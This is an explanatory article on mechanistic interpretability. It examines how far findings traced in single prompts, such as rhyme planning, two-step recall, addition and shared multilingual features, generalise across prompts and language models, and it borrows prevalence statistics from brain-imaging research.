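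One advantage of a template is that researchers can sometimes test every prompt that fits it. Ameisen and colleagues examined addition on all 10,000 prompts that ask for the sum of two numbers from 0 to 99, so there is no sampling error within that population. But each sum counts equally, and 81% of them involve two two-digit numbers, which is unlikely to match the arithmetic questions people ask.

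The frequency also depends on how narrowly the researcher defines the mechanism. One feature that Ameisen and colleagues found responds when the model adds a number ending in 6 to a number ending in 9. If it responded only then, it would be active on 200 of the 10,000 sums, or 2%. A researcher who defined the mechanism more broadly, as looking up the last digit of the sum from the last digits of the two numbers, might find it on nearly all of them. Neither definition is wrong, but a reader who applies the frequency of one to the other could be off by a factor of fifty.

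The 50% match between the replacement model and the original is a frequency measured over a carefully stated population. Ameisen and colleagues excluded easy tokens, which they call "boring" and which would probably have raised the rate. They were right to do so, since matches on easy tokens would have provided little information about their method, but anyone citing the rate should also mention the filter.

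### The same problem in brain imaging

Neuroscientists encountered the problem of telling "some" from "most" when they began to use classifiers on brain scans. In a typical study, volunteers look at two kinds of pictures while a scanner records their brain activity, and a program learns to guess from the activity which kind a volunteer is seeing. Researchers would use a t-test to check whether the program's average accuracy across volunteers was above the 50% expected by chance, and treat a significant result as evidence that the effect was typical of people in general.

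Allefeld, Görgen and Haynes (2015), in *Valid population inference for information-based imaging*, argued that the test can't support that conclusion. Brain activity either carries information about the picture or it doesn't, so a person's true accuracy can never be below chance, although a noisy estimate of it can. The average over a population can therefore equal 50% only if everybody is at exactly 50%. A researcher who rejects this hypothesis has established its logical opposite, which is that at least one person is above 50%. In symbols, if $a_k$ is the true accuracy of person $k$ and $a_0$ is chance,

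$$\text{not } (\forall k:\ a_k = a_0) \quad \Longleftrightarrow \quad \exists k:\ a_k > a_0$$

Allefeld and colleagues call the right-hand side "a statement of existence". In their simulations, the t-test was often significant even when only a small minority of the simulated population had the effect. More variation between people made significance easier to reach.

Interpretability researchers can make the same mistake with many prompts. A team might measure what fraction of each answer a pathway accounts for and average it over 200 prompts. The fraction can't be negative, so a few prompts on which the pathway operates are enough to raise the average above zero. A significant average would establish only that the pathway operates on some prompts in the population, which one good trace might already have shown.

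The alternative that Allefeld and colleagues recommend is prevalence inference, which tests a hypothesis about the share of people who have the effect. Call this share $\gamma$ and suppose it is no larger than some threshold $\gamma_0$. They look at the lowest accuracy among the $N$ people in the sample. Let $u$ be the chance that a person without the effect would do at least that well by luck. For people with the effect, they assume the worst case, in which everyone does that well. The chance that all $N$ people reach the observed level is then at most

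$$\left[(1-\gamma_0)\,u + \gamma_0\right]^N$$

If this comes to 5% or less, the researcher can conclude that more than a share $\gamma_0$ of the population has the effect. With perfect data, where $u$ is zero, the largest threshold the researcher can reject is $0.05^{1/N}$. For one person, that is 5%, the same one-sided bound as for one random prompt. It rises to 22% for two people, 47% for four and 55% for five. Allefeld and colleagues propose calling an effect "typical" when most of the population has it. By that standard, a researcher needs at least five random cases, all showing the effect, to call it typical.

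They tried the method on brain scans of 12 volunteers who had looked at pictures of objects from four categories. In about 27% of the small blocks of brain tissue they examined, they could reject the hypothesis that nobody's activity carried information about the category. In about half of those blocks, they could also conclude that more than 70% of the population had the effect, the highest figure their procedure could give with 12 people. They add that no statistical test could show that an effect is present in everyone, which is a useful warning against writing that a model "always" does something.

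Ince and colleagues estimate the frequency itself and its uncertainty, rather than a lower bound, which is conservative by design. They count how many people show the effect in an individual test, correct for the 5% of people without the effect who would pass by chance, and calculate which population shares fit the count. If 24 of 30 people pass, the best estimate is 79%, and the share lies between 61% and 91% with 96% probability. The method needs a random sample from the population being studied. They also note that researchers who study individuals intensively often have to treat their findings as case studies, because nothing connects those individuals to a population.

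Ince and colleagues proposed the method from the start for other units besides people, such as single neurons, and *Within-participant statistics for cognitive science* (Ince, Kay and Schyns, 2022) added deep neural networks. The 2022 paper also lists as a limitation that the method cannot be applied to data from a single participant. This is because the formula gives a best estimate of 100% for one success in one trial, whether the true share is near 100% or near zero.

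The formulas work the same way for prompts as for people, but they assume that each case is an independent draw. That is roughly true of people recruited separately, but usually not of prompts that one researcher writes in an afternoon. Thirty versions of the Dallas question with different Texan cities might all succeed or fail together, because they would rely on the same Texas features. Counting them as thirty independent cases would give a narrow interval around a frequency that applies only to questions about Texas.

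## How common did rhyme planning prove to be?

Other researchers have tested rhyme planning more thoroughly than any other mechanism that Lindsey and colleagues described. They have looked for it in further poems, in computer code and in more than 20 openly available models. None of them could examine Claude 3.5 Haiku, because Anthropic does not publish its weights. They mostly found improvisation in the smallest models, which chose a word only when they had to write it, and more signs of planning in larger models, though one team reports planning at every size it tested. None of these studies measured how often a model plans its rhymes when nobody intervenes.

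### The couplet in Claude 3.5 Haiku

The full prompt for the "rabbit" couplet was "A rhyming couplet:" followed by the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it,". Taking the most probable token at each step, the model continued "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Lindsey and colleagues began their analysis with the last word. An important part of the graph was at the newline token, before the second line. Features active on the word "it" activated features for rhymes in "eet", "it" and "et", which activated features for "rabbit" and "habit". From there the graph led to features at the end of the second line that promote "rabbit". If the model had improvised, features for the rhyme and features for the meaning would have combined at the end of that line to produce the word.

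The researchers then suppressed the "rabbit" and "habit" features and injected a feature for "green" that they had found in another poem. They tried this at each token position in turn, and the last word changed only when they did it at the newline. If the injected feature simply made "green" more probable wherever it was active, it should have worked best just before the last word.

The researchers also asked whether the planned word affects the words leading up to it. In a graph for the word "like", the same "rabbit" features promoted features for comparisons, which are active before phrases such as "like a". When they suppressed "rabbit", the model ended the line with "habit" instead, writing "His hunger was a powerful habit".

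Injecting features could also change a whole line. One poem began "The silver moon casts its gentle light," and the model normally continued "Illuminating the peaceful night". With the "green" feature injected, it wrote "Upon the meadow's verdant green", and with the "rabbit" feature, it wrote about the path of "a lone white rabbit". Both new lines lead sensibly to the inserted word, which is hard to explain if the model only chose that word at the end.

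### Half of the poems and 70% of the injections

Anthropic wrote in its summary of this work that Claude plans what it will say many words ahead, but did not say how often. The paper gives two figures that a reader might take for a frequency.

Lindsey and colleagues report in a footnote that they found features for planned words in "about half" of poems. If gaps in their transcoder hid planned words in the rest, the true rate of planning is above one half and could be close to 100%. If the model doesn't always plan, one half may be about right. The footnote doesn't give the number of poems or how the researchers chose them, so readers can't calculate a margin of error.

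Treating one half as a lower limit assumes that the features influenced the line that followed. A feature for a later word can be active on the newline without having any such influence. Lindsey and colleagues showed with interventions that the features mattered in the "rabbit" couplet, but the figure in the footnote is the share of poems in which they found such features. A study of a simpler task, described below, shows that a model can have active planning features and barely use them.

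The second figure is 70%, the share of cases across 25 poems in which the model ended its line with a word that the researchers had injected. If every poem received both "rabbit" and "green", the model used the injected word in 35 of 50 cases. The count may include near misses, because one of the listed successes for "rabbit" ends in "hare". The figure measures steering, so it gives neither an upper nor a lower bound on how often the model plans.

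### Telling planning from improvisation

To look for planning on many prompts, researchers need a rule for recognising it that does not depend on someone reading each graph. Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, proposed two criteria. They took their features from sparse autoencoders, which re-describe the activity of a layer in much the same way that a transcoder re-describes its computation. Suppose the model is about to write a token $y_n$ and will later write a token $y_m$. A feature active before $y_n$ counts as planning for $y_m$ if it passes both tests:

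- **Future-token encoding.** The token $y_m$ is among those that the feature promotes most strongly.
- **Precursor influence.** When the researchers subtract a multiple of the feature and let the model continue, $y_n$ changes, at least one token between $y_n$ and $y_m$ changes, and $y_m$ disappears from the output.

If a feature promotes $y_m$ but affects the output only just before $y_m$, the researchers call it improvisation. They label two kinds of ambiguous case "can't say." In one, $y_m$ already appears in the prompt, so the model may just be attending to it. In the other, suppressing the feature turns the output into nonsense, which would remove $y_m$ whether or not the model had planned it.

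*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026), co-written by *Circuit Tracing*'s lead author, sets a stricter standard. It requires that an internal representation of a later word cause the model both to write that word (forward planning) and to write a context that suits it (backward planning). In the paper's example, "The capital of Texas is Austin", the model may represent "Austin" as soon as it reads "Texas", but this doesn't meet the standard because the model would write "is" next anyway.

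The same line can count as planned under one definition but not the other. Nainani and colleagues only require the words in between to change when researchers suppress the plan, whereas Hanna and Ameisen require those words to prepare for the planned one. A disturbance that changes the middle of a line at random could meet the weaker requirement. Neither team accepts that a model has planned just because researchers can predict a later word from its internal activity. Hanna and Ameisen point out that researchers could also do this with a model counting by twos, which requires no planning.

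### A small model improvises the same couplet

Nainani and colleagues gave the "grab it" prompt to a version of Gemma-2-2B that had been instruction-tuned, meaning trained further to follow requests. Gemma-2-2B is an open model from Google with about two billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training. The tuned model completed the couplet with "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit." The line rhymes, but no group of features met both criteria at any point while the model was writing it.

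The researchers then examined by hand the features behind the word "habit". One group responded to sounds such as "et", and another to ideas of compulsion such as "had to grab" and "must". The features that promote "habit" affected the output only at the last step. From this they formed the working hypothesis that the model combined sound and theme at the end of the line, the mechanism Lindsey and colleagues had expected to find in Claude 3.5 Haiku.

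This result comes from one prompt in one small model, so it supports an existence claim about improvisation, just as the original trace supports one about planning. It shows that a good rhyme isn't evidence of planning, since a model can produce one either way. The finding of no planning also depends on the autoencoders, which the researchers had to take from the version of the model without instruction tuning.

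### A rate, with a choice of denominators

The same team later measured how often planning occurs, but in code rather than verse. From a standard set of basic programming problems, they used the first 60 that the instruction-tuned model solved correctly. In one, the task is to arrange a list of digits into the largest possible number, which the model does by sorting them. Just before the model wrote "digits", a feature was already promoting "sort". When the researchers suppressed that feature, the model began with "max" instead, never sorted the list and failed the tests.

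Nainani and colleagues labelled 13 of the 60 tasks as planning and 11 as improvisation, and gave the other 36 neither label. The rate of planning is 54% of the 24 labelled tasks, or 22% of all 60. If the model had planned on all 36 unlabelled tasks, the rate across all 60 would be 82%. If the 24 labelled tasks were a random sample, the exact 95% interval around the 54% would run from about 33% to 74%.

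None of these figures applies to programming tasks in general. Keeping only tasks that the model solved could raise or lower the share that involve planning, depending on whether planning makes failure more likely. Results from the version without instruction tuning suggest that planning does make failure more likely. That version solved all 11 improvisation tasks but only 7 of the 13 planning tasks. It planned on many of the tasks it failed, and its plans were sometimes wrong. On one problem that asks for a formula, it had two competing plans, and it gave the correct formula when the researchers suppressed features for a minus sign.

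The prevalence of planning also depends on whether one counts tasks or tokens. Nainani and colleagues found that the model could switch between planning and improvising from one token to the next, so a single label for a whole task can hide a mix of the two. They found no clear rule for when the model used which strategy. Under their criteria, a plan can reach any distance ahead, even a single token. Planning "sort" while writing "digits" is a much smaller feat than planning the last word of a line of verse before the line begins, although both count as planning.

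### Planning one word ahead

Hanna and Ameisen designed a task in which planning over a very short distance is easy to detect. They gave models sentences to continue, such as "Someone who handles financial records is". The natural completion is "an accountant", and to choose "an" over "a", the model needs some information about the noun that follows.

They tested five models from Alibaba's Qwen-3 family, with between 0.6 and 14 billion parameters. All five wrote "a" on more than 80% of the prompts that called for it, but only the 14-billion-parameter model did as well on prompts that called for "an". The two smallest always wrote "a", and of the two in the middle, the larger did better. A related test suggests that the smaller models failed even when they could find the answer. Asked how many dogs were left, models below 14 billion parameters could work out that the answer was one, but they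 wrote phrases such as "there are 1 dog".

The researchers used attribution graphs to find features for "accountant" that activated features for "an". Setting the planning features to zero made the correct article less likely on prompts that called for "an". On prompts the models got wrong, multiplying these features by five made "an" much more likely, while boosting random features did not. The method also worked on the models with 4 and 8 billion parameters, which suggests that they have an immature version of the same mechanism.

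On prompts that called for "a", these interventions had almost no effect. The graphs contained about as many planning features as on the "an" prompts, but the model writes "a" by default and needed no plan. So a count of prompts on which such features are active would be much higher than a count of prompts on which they affect the output, and the gap would depend on how many nouns in the sample begin with a vowel. The "about half" of poems in Claude 3.5 Haiku is a count of poems on which planning features are active.

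### Do the middle words prepare the rhyme?

For rhymes, Hanna and Ameisen stated their prompt population clearly. They had a larger Qwen-3 model write couplets on 43 topics, kept 985 first lines and asked each of the five models for a second line. The 14-billion-parameter model produced an exact rhyme about 60% of the time, and about 80% when matching vowels also counted. The researchers then traced up to 100 successful couplets per model.

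In the typical graph for the larger models, the model starts the second line with little planning. In one couplet, the first line ends in "stayed" and the model's second line is "Hope flickers where the shadows laid". About halfway through the second line, features that mark the approaching end of a line become active. They make the model attend back to the end of the first line and bring forward features for the sound "-ayed", which eventually produce "laid".

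The researchers tested whether this counts as planning by suppressing the rhyme features at the end of the first line and boosting those for a different rhyme taken from another couplet. The two largest models changed their rhyme. The 14-billion model matched the new rhyme exactly about 40% of the time, which is respectable given that it rhymes 60% of the time without intervention. The researchers count this as forward planning.

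Hanna and Ameisen also tested whether steering had changed the middle of the line to suit the new rhyme. They removed the last word from both the original and the steered line, then let the model finish each one while still steering it towards the new rhyme. It produced the new rhyme equally often from both lines. Steering had changed the earlier words, but the changes did not make the new rhyme more likely, so the experiment gave little evidence of backward planning. In a small minority of couplets, the researchers found features for one specific upcoming word, such as "night" before the phrase "in the night". They conclude that planning several tokens ahead is rare even in the 14-billion-parameter model, but give no frequency more precise than "rare" and "a small minority".

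Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026), in *What's the plan?*, reached a more positive conclusion from a wider range of models. They tested 23 versions of Gemma, Qwen and Llama models, with between 1 and 32 billion parameters, and avoided transcoders altogether. For each of ten families of rhyming words, they collected 105 first lines, using 85 to build their intervention and 20 to test it. They averaged the model's activity at one position over the lines with each rhyme and took the difference as a steering vector:

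$$s = 1.5 \times \left(\bar{x}_{\text{new rhyme}} - \bar{x}_{\text{old rhyme}}\right)$$

They added $s$ to the residual stream at a single token while the model read the first line of a new couplet. When that token was the last word of the line, steering worked in all 23 models. The new rhyme appeared about as often as the natural one did without steering, except in the models that rhymed worst.

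Changing the rhyme in this way does not by itself distinguish planning from improvisation. If steering makes the model treat "pain", the last word of the first line, as "sick", a model that improvises by rhyming with that word will rhyme with "sick" too. Maar and colleagues therefore also tested the middle words. They deleted the last word of the second line and had the model complete the line without seeing the first. If the line had been leading up to a particular rhyme, the model should produce that rhyme more often than chance. All 23 models did. Lines written under steering also led to the new rhyme about as often as unsteered lines led to the original one.

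The topic of the first line could explain part of the unsteered result. After a first line about a bird's wing, the second line is likely to be about birds too, and "sing" is a natural ending for it even if the model didn't choose the word in advance. Topic doesn't explain the steered result as well, because the rhyme changed while the first line's topic stayed the same. The steered result is the study's best evidence that the models plan their rhymes.

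But this evidence is an average, and as with the brain scans discussed earlier, an average above chance shows that the model prepares the rhyme in some lines but leaves open whether it does so in most. The model also seems to plan only a short distance ahead. In the four couplets that Maar and colleagues analysed in detail in Gemma-2-9B, the steered and unsteered lines diverge only two to five words before the end. Steering changed the end of one line from "enduring every trick" to "enduring sun and rain". Two attention heads accounted for between 59% and 93% of the steering effect in these examples. They read from the end of the first line throughout the second but contributed mainly towards its end. Hanna and Ameisen describe a similar late use of the first line and say that the model has done little planning.

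The two teams therefore disagree less than their conclusions suggest. Maar and colleagues call implicit planning "a universal mechanism" that starts at one billion parameters, while Hanna and Ameisen write that even large models seldom plan far ahead. Both could be right if many models prepare the last few words of a line and few prepare the whole line. Their tests of the middle words also differ in sensitivity. Hanna and Ameisen let the model see the first line, and Maar and colleagues removed it. In Hanna and Ameisen's test, the model could therefore find the rhyme in the first line whatever the middle words were.

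### Is there a plan at the line break?

The most distinctive part of the original finding was that the plan was on the newline before the second line. Maar and colleagues also steered at the newline, and the effect was pronounced only in Gemma-2-9B and Gemma-3-27B, the open models that most resemble Claude 3.5 Haiku in this respect.

*Where's the Plan?* (2026) used probes, simple programs trained to predict the rhyming word from the model's activity at a given position. The probes did much better at the last word of the first line and at the newline than at later positions, and the signal at the newline was stronger in larger Qwen, Gemma and Llama models. The paper calls these representations "planning-compatible", which is appropriately cautious because a probe can read information that the model never uses. Gemma-3-27B was the only model in which causal tests confirmed that this information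 was used, and the paper traced that use to five attention heads.

Jacopin (2026), in *Planning or Improvisation?*, made the most detailed attempt to reproduce the result in small models. He split the original finding into three claims:

- The intervention works at only one position.
- That position is the newline before the line.
- Features for the planned word are active there before the model writes the line.

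The claim about a single position could be true of a model that improvises, so the finding is evidence of planning only if the other two claims also hold. Jacopin tested all three claims on seven combinations of model, transcoder and rhyme, using four open models with 0.6 to 2.6 billion parameters.

In his main experiment, each prompt was a four-line poem that stopped just before its last word. He suppressed features for the natural rhyme, injected one for another rhyme, and tried this at every position in the prompt. In all seven combinations the intervention worked at a single position. In six this was the last token of the prompt, right before the rhyme, and in the seventh it was the token before that, so it was never the newline. The effect was large enough to change what the model would write in only two combinations, where the injected word reached probabilities of 0.48 and 0.85.

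A reviewer objected that injecting a word-promoting feature might always work best just before the next word, whatever the model had planned. Jacopin checked this by injecting randomly chosen features in three of the combinations. These also worked best at the last position in most draws, although in the two strong combinations they were far weaker than the real feature. So the single effective position shows where injection has the most effect, which need not be where the model makes its choice.

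These prompts left the model nothing to plan, because only one word was missing. In another experiment, Jacopin stopped the prompt at the line break before the fourth line, intervened there and let the model write the whole line. He collected 8,640 lines with and without interventions. With one of his two transcoders for Gemma-2-2B, the injected word "around" became the first word of the line in 703 of 720 samples, but the intervention had little effect beyond that word and did not change the rhyme at the end. A typical result was "Around the town, she went about", which still ends on the rhyme of the original poem.

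Lindsey and colleagues traced back from "rabbit" to the features that had contributed to it. Jacopin had no tool for drawing attribution graphs with these transcoders, so he searched for features whose output promotes rhyming words. That search favours features that write a word immediately over features that plan one, so his null result might reflect the search method more than the model.

He removed this objection with a test that needs no features. He wrote pairs of poems that were identical up to the last word of the third line, where the rhyme differed. Then he replaced all of Gemma-2-2B's activity at the newline after that word, in every layer, with its activity at the same point in the other poem. If the newline held the plan, the model should then have rhymed with the other poem. It did so in 11 of 1,260 lines, compared with 4 without the replacement, a difference small enough to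 be chance ($p = 0.12$). The test could have detected a rate of 1.4%. The newline activity differed between the paired poems, so it contained information about the rhyme word, but the model made no measurable use of it for the rhyme.

The result is strong evidence against a plan at the newline in this model, but weaker evidence against planning of any kind. The replacement left the last word of the third line unchanged, so the model could still get the rhyme from there. Maar and colleagues suggest that some information takes this direct route even in models where steering at the newline works.

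Jacopin's evidence is also narrow. The main experiment used one prompt for each combination. The 8,640 lines are many samples from a handful of poems, so they are weak evidence of how results vary between poems. The replacement test covers one model. The small models rhyme reliably only when the prompt sets them up to, which limits the poems he could use. By his estimate, Claude 3.5 Haiku is 100 to 1,000 times larger than the models he tested. He concludes that he did not recover a plan at the newline, but he does not claim to have refuted one. An earlier version of the paper presented improvisation as a finding, but he withdrew that claim after reviewers objected.

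### What is established for each model

The table gives the most that the evidence supports for each model or group of models.

| Model | Finding on planning | Study |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | Planned "rabbit" at the line break and wrote towards it; features for planned words in about half of an unstated number of poems | Lindsey and colleagues |
| Gemma-2-2B, instruction-tuned | Improvised the same couplet; planned on 13 of 60 coding tasks, with 36 unlabelled | Nainani and colleagues |
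| Gemma-2-2B, without instruction tuning | No detectable use of the line break for the rhyme | Jacopin |
| Qwen-3, 0.6 to 14 billion parameters | Planned one word ahead, reliably only at the largest size; rarely planned several words ahead in couplets | Hanna and Ameisen |
| Gemma-2-9B and Gemma-3-27B | Steering at the line break changed the rhyme, as in Claude 3.5 Haiku | Maar and colleagues |
| 23 open models, 1 to 32 billion parameters | Second lines led up to their rhyme more often than chance | Maar and colleagues |

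Claude 3.5 Haiku planned the "rabbit" rhyme in the "grab it" couplet, and Gemma-2-2B planned ahead in some code. Both cases contradict the claim that language models only ever choose the next word. But Gemma-2-2B improvised the same couplet, so not all language models plan their rhymes as Claude 3.5 Haiku did there.

These studies do not establish how common rhyme planning is in any model. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, the best available figure is a count, which nobody else can check, of active features in poems. For the open models, researchers measured how well steering works, how often lines lead up to their rhyme on average, or whether a particular position matters. To turn any of these into a frequency, they would have to classify individual lines from a stated set of poems as planned or improvised, as Nainani and colleagues did for code.

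Larger models seem to plan more, which makes frequent planning plausible in a model as capable as Claude 3.5 Haiku but doesn't establish it. Hanna and Ameisen found more planning in larger Qwen-3 models, and Maar and colleagues found stronger signs of it in larger models and in instruction-tuned ones. But size isn't the only difference between these models, and the trend is not smooth among the smallest ones. Jacopin measured slightly larger effects in the 0.6-billion Qwen-3 model than in the 1.7-billion one, although both were tiny and transcoder quality may explain the difference. Even the largest Qwen-3 model that Hanna and Ameisen traced rarely planned far ahead.

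## How far do the other well-known examples extend?

Lindsey and colleagues traced several other kinds of prompt besides the rhyming couplet, and the evidence beyond the traced prompts varies widely. It covers 10,000 sums for one arithmetic feature, but no other invented citation for their explanation of an invented citation. Researchers who counted something usually counted how often a feature was active or how often an intervention worked. These figures can be evidence about the share of prompts on which the model uses the mechanism, but they don't measure it directly.

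### Two-step recall

In the original paper, the evidence for the route from Dallas through Texas to Austin is that prompt, a matching graph for Oakland and the five swaps, all in one model and with nearly the same wording. Several groups then rebuilt the method for open models, and researchers from five organisations describe the results in *The Circuits Research Landscape* (Lindsey, Ameisen et al., 2025). On the prompt "The state containing Dallas has its capital in", Gemma-2-2B activated features for Texas and then features that promote "Austin", and its graph also contained the shortcut. This extends the existence claim to a second model, on almost the same question.

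Birardi and Paulo (2026), in *Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting*, ran the swap on a much larger scale, also in Gemma-2-2B. They took one city from each of the 50 US states, put each city into the Dallas question and generated 50 attribution graphs. A program sorted the features of each graph into groups, such as those for the city, the state and the capital, by checking which words each feature responded to in a few short test sentences. For every ordered pair of states, 2,450 in all, Birardi and Paulo suppressed groups from the first state's graph, amplified the matching groups from the second, and checked whether the model went on to name the second state's capital. They ran seven variants of each swap:

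| Features swapped | Pairs on which the answer changed to the new capital |
|---|---|
| City | 8.3% |
| State | 24.1% |
| Capital | 19.8% |
| City and state | 15.8% |
| City and capital | 15.9% |
| State and capital | 43.6% |
| All three | 31.5% |

State features redirected the answer about three times as often as city features. Birardi and Paulo's explanation is that city features encode what the model reads, whereas state and capital features encode what it should produce. Adding the city features to a swap of state and capital features lowered the success rate from 43.6% to 31.5%. If the model works from city to state to capital, a change to the city features would have to alter the state before it could affect the answer, so it could fail at either step. But distance from the answer can't be the whole explanation, because the capital features are closer to the answer than the state features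 and did slightly worse.

The middle step did not have an advantage in every subject. On questions about who wrote the book in which a character appears, swapping the book features worked on 63.3% of 90 pairs, while swapping the character features worked on 8.9%. On questions about who founded the company behind a product, swapping the company features worked on 9.1% of 132 pairs, while swapping the founder features worked on 16.7%. On questions about who painted famous paintings, swapping the painter features almost never worked.

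The study's headline success rate for the states is 72.8%, but that counts a pair as a success if any of the seven variants worked, with the strength tuned to that pair. Random features tested with the same choice of variants and strengths succeeded on 0.7% of pairs, so the labelled groups clearly carry the relevant information. The best rate for a single fixed intervention is 43.6%.

The 2,450 pairs also provide less information than 2,450 independent tests would, because they all come from 50 graphs and whether a swap worked depended largely on the target state. Swaps towards Nevada, Maine, New Hampshire, Vermont and Alaska rarely succeeded. Birardi and Paulo attribute this to the low probability that the model gives these capitals in the first place. The success rates, like the 70% for injected rhymes, measure how often steering worked. The swaps support a much broader existence claim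 than the Dallas prompt does, because features for many states can direct the answer.

### How often does the state matter?

Zahedi, Zhu and Wu (2026), in *MicroLens*, came closer to measuring a rate of use. They studied Gemma-3-4B-it, a newer Google model with about four billion parameters, using a "lens" that translates the model's internal activity at one word and layer into the words it tends to lead to. On questions about the capital of the state or country containing a given city, the state or country was readable at the city's name from as early as layer 7 of 34. Replacing the part of the activity there that read as the old state with a new one could redirect the answer 92–98% of the time.

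Zahedi and colleagues included only questions that the model answered correctly, which were 25 of 46 about US cities and 30 of 51 about cities elsewhere. The high rate therefore applies to slightly more than half of the questions, and the model may have failed at one of the two steps on the rest. The edit inserts a new state as well as removing the old one, so a direct association between city and capital might still contribute without the edit. Even so, the results support something close to a prevalence claim: when Gemma-3-4B-it answers a question of this form correctly, the state or country represented at the city's name can almost always determine the answer.

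The same experiments show that being able to read a state inside the model doesn't mean the model uses it. On the Dallas prompt, the lens also showed "Texas" at the last word of the question, a layer or more before "Austin". The model did not use the state or country information at that position, even though "Texas" looks like the middle step of the reasoning.

Other work suggests that how often models use two-step reasoning depends heavily on the type of question. In *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?*, Khandelwal and Pavlick (2025) examined questions that require recalling two facts and found two mechanisms. In one, the model computes the intermediate fact first, and in the other it reaches the answer directly, with no detectable sign of the intermediate fact. The direct mechanism dominates when the step from question to answer corresponds to a simple shift in the model's embedding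 space, where it represents words as lists of numbers. The intermediate fact could still be present but undetected. Even so, the finding fits the shortcut in the Dallas graph, and it means that a rate for state capitals would not transfer to other pairs of facts.

*Physics of Language Models* (2026) reports a much lower success rate for a different task, in which the prompt states the facts and the model only has to connect them. The prompt had seven short sentences, made up of three people's birth years, three statements that one person was born in the same year as another, and a question. Guessing among the three years would score 33.3%. The best models, with 8 billion parameters and trained on a trillion tokens, scored about 50%, and adding 500 tokens of background text removed most of their advantage over guessing. If a model guesses whenever it doesn't work out the answer, a score of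 50% means that it worked out the answer about a quarter of the time.

None of these studies examined Claude 3.5 Haiku, so they cannot confirm or refute that it "routinely" reasons in several steps. They do show how vague "routinely" is, since the frequency could be near 100% for capitals the model knows and far lower for a chain of facts it has just read.

### Adding 36 and 59

The addition example draws on the most prompts, because Lindsey and colleagues plotted the activity of each feature on the 36 + 59 graph over all 10,000 sums. These plots show whether a feature responds to a last digit, an approximate size or one particular sum, so the labels on this graph are better supported than labels based on a single prompt could be.

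The 10,000 prompts show when each feature is active. A claim about how often the model adds this way would also need evidence that these features, or similar ones, determine the answer on most of the sums.

The researchers found that the feature for adding numbers that end in 6 and 9 also activates on text other than plain sums. One example is a table of astronomical observations in which a period began at minute 6 and would last about 39 minutes, so the next number to write was 45. The feature also activates on academic citations. Volume 36 of the journal *Polymer* appeared in 1995, and because the journal's volumes count up from 1959, a model can get the last digit of the year by adding 6 and 9. When the researchers replaced the feature with one for adding two numbers that end in 9, the model's predicted year changed from 1995 to 1998.

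This is good evidence that the model reuses one component in very different contexts. It also shows how much a narrow set of prompts can miss, since no "a + b" prompt would contain a citation. But the researchers found these texts by looking where the feature was active, so we can't use them to estimate how often the model uses it when a text calls for addition.

Researchers working with open models have questioned whether such features are the right description. Kantamneni and Tegmark found that models represent numbers along a helix, a spiral that encodes both size and repeating patterns such as the last digit, and add them using trigonometry. Attribution graphs of the same task instead show a table of separate features for particular combinations of numbers. The joint publication attributes the difference to the transcoders, which are trained to preserve information but not geometry and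 can therefore "shatter" a smooth structure into pieces. It calls attribution graphs "execution traces", which can show how the model computes 57 + 39 but don't directly show how it computes x + y. Researchers found the helix only by studying many related prompts together.

*Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism*, by the AI company Goodfire, shows that a single prompt can give a misleading picture of what a feature does. It starts from the prompt "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17", which the small model GPT-2 should complete with a number above 11. The researchers built a graph for this prompt, chose its most influential features, and examined them on about 100 versions of the prompt with different starting years. On 1711, the top feature for the answer "18" looked like part of a comparison, because it promoted years above 12 and suppressed lower ones. The other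 starting years showed that the feature's effect depended little on the input. It would promote 62 even when the starting year ended in 90.

Another feature contributed only when the starting year was between 6 and 14. A graph for a war that began in 1760 would not have contained it, and a researcher who started with that graph would presumably have described the mechanism with different parts. The features also differed from the individual neurons earlier researchers had found for this task, which promote years above the starting year and suppress those below it. Checking 100 prompts corrected what the single prompt seemed to show about each feature, but it did not give Goodfire a frequency.

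### Opposites in three languages

In the antonym example, 20 of 27 features are active in all three languages, and 10 are influential in all three. These counts describe how similar the graphs for that one question are and give no information about other questions.

In further interventions, Lindsey and colleagues replaced the size features on the word "small" in each language with heat features from an English prompt about "hot". The model then gave the opposite of "hot" in the right language each time. They also found the same important features active in every language on another set of simple prompts. Several prompts therefore support the existence claim that Claude 3.5 Haiku can process a question through components its languages share.

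To estimate how general the sharing is, the researchers turned to ordinary text. They collected paragraphs on a range of topics, had Claude translate them into French and Chinese, and recorded which features were active anywhere in each version. For each paragraph, pair of languages and layer of the model, they calculated

$$\text{overlap} = \frac{\text{number of features active in both versions}}{\text{number of features active in at least one}}$$

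If each version activates 100 features and 50 of them are shared, the measure gives an overlap of 50 out of 150, or one third, rather than half. The researchers calculated the same fraction for unrelated paragraphs, which separates features that follow the meaning from features active on nearly any text.

"On the Biology of a Large Language Model" reports that the first and last layers are highly specific to each language and the middle layers much less so. The overlap between languages was greater in Claude 3.5 Haiku than in a smaller model, particularly for languages that use different scripts, such as English and Chinese. Few of the other examples include a measurement like this, made over a stated kind of text with a suitable control. However, it measures shared activity, which the antonym counts show can be about twice as common as shared influence. Comparing two models also gives only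 weak evidence for a trend with size.

The paper also reports that the multilingual features for "large" are often more strongly connected to the English word than to its French or Chinese equivalents. The researchers interpret this as evidence that English is the model's default output. High overlap in the middle layers therefore doesn't mean that the languages have equal roles in the model.

Counting shared features in other models will also require tools that work in each language. When Birardi and Paulo tried their automatic grouping on a French antonym prompt, the results were incoherent until they gave it a list of French function words, such as articles and prepositions. Without that correction, they could have mistaken a fault in the tool for a difference between the languages.

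### Known and unknown names

The example about names is the basis for an account of why language models make things up. In this account, features for familiar names and known answers suppress the "can't answer" features. Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku which sport Michael Jordan plays, then asked the same about Michael Batkin, an unfamiliar name. The model's output for Batkin was an apology for not finding a record of him. The "can't answer" features were active, driven by features for unfamiliar names and by features that respond to the dialogue format.

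Interventions mostly supported this account. Activating the "known answer" features on the Batkin prompt made the model name a sport, such as chess, apparently at random. Suppressing them on the Jordan prompt sometimes led to answers such as "Hypothetical". But activating the features for unknown names did not make the model refuse to answer about Jordan, and the researchers think they found only part of the mechanism.

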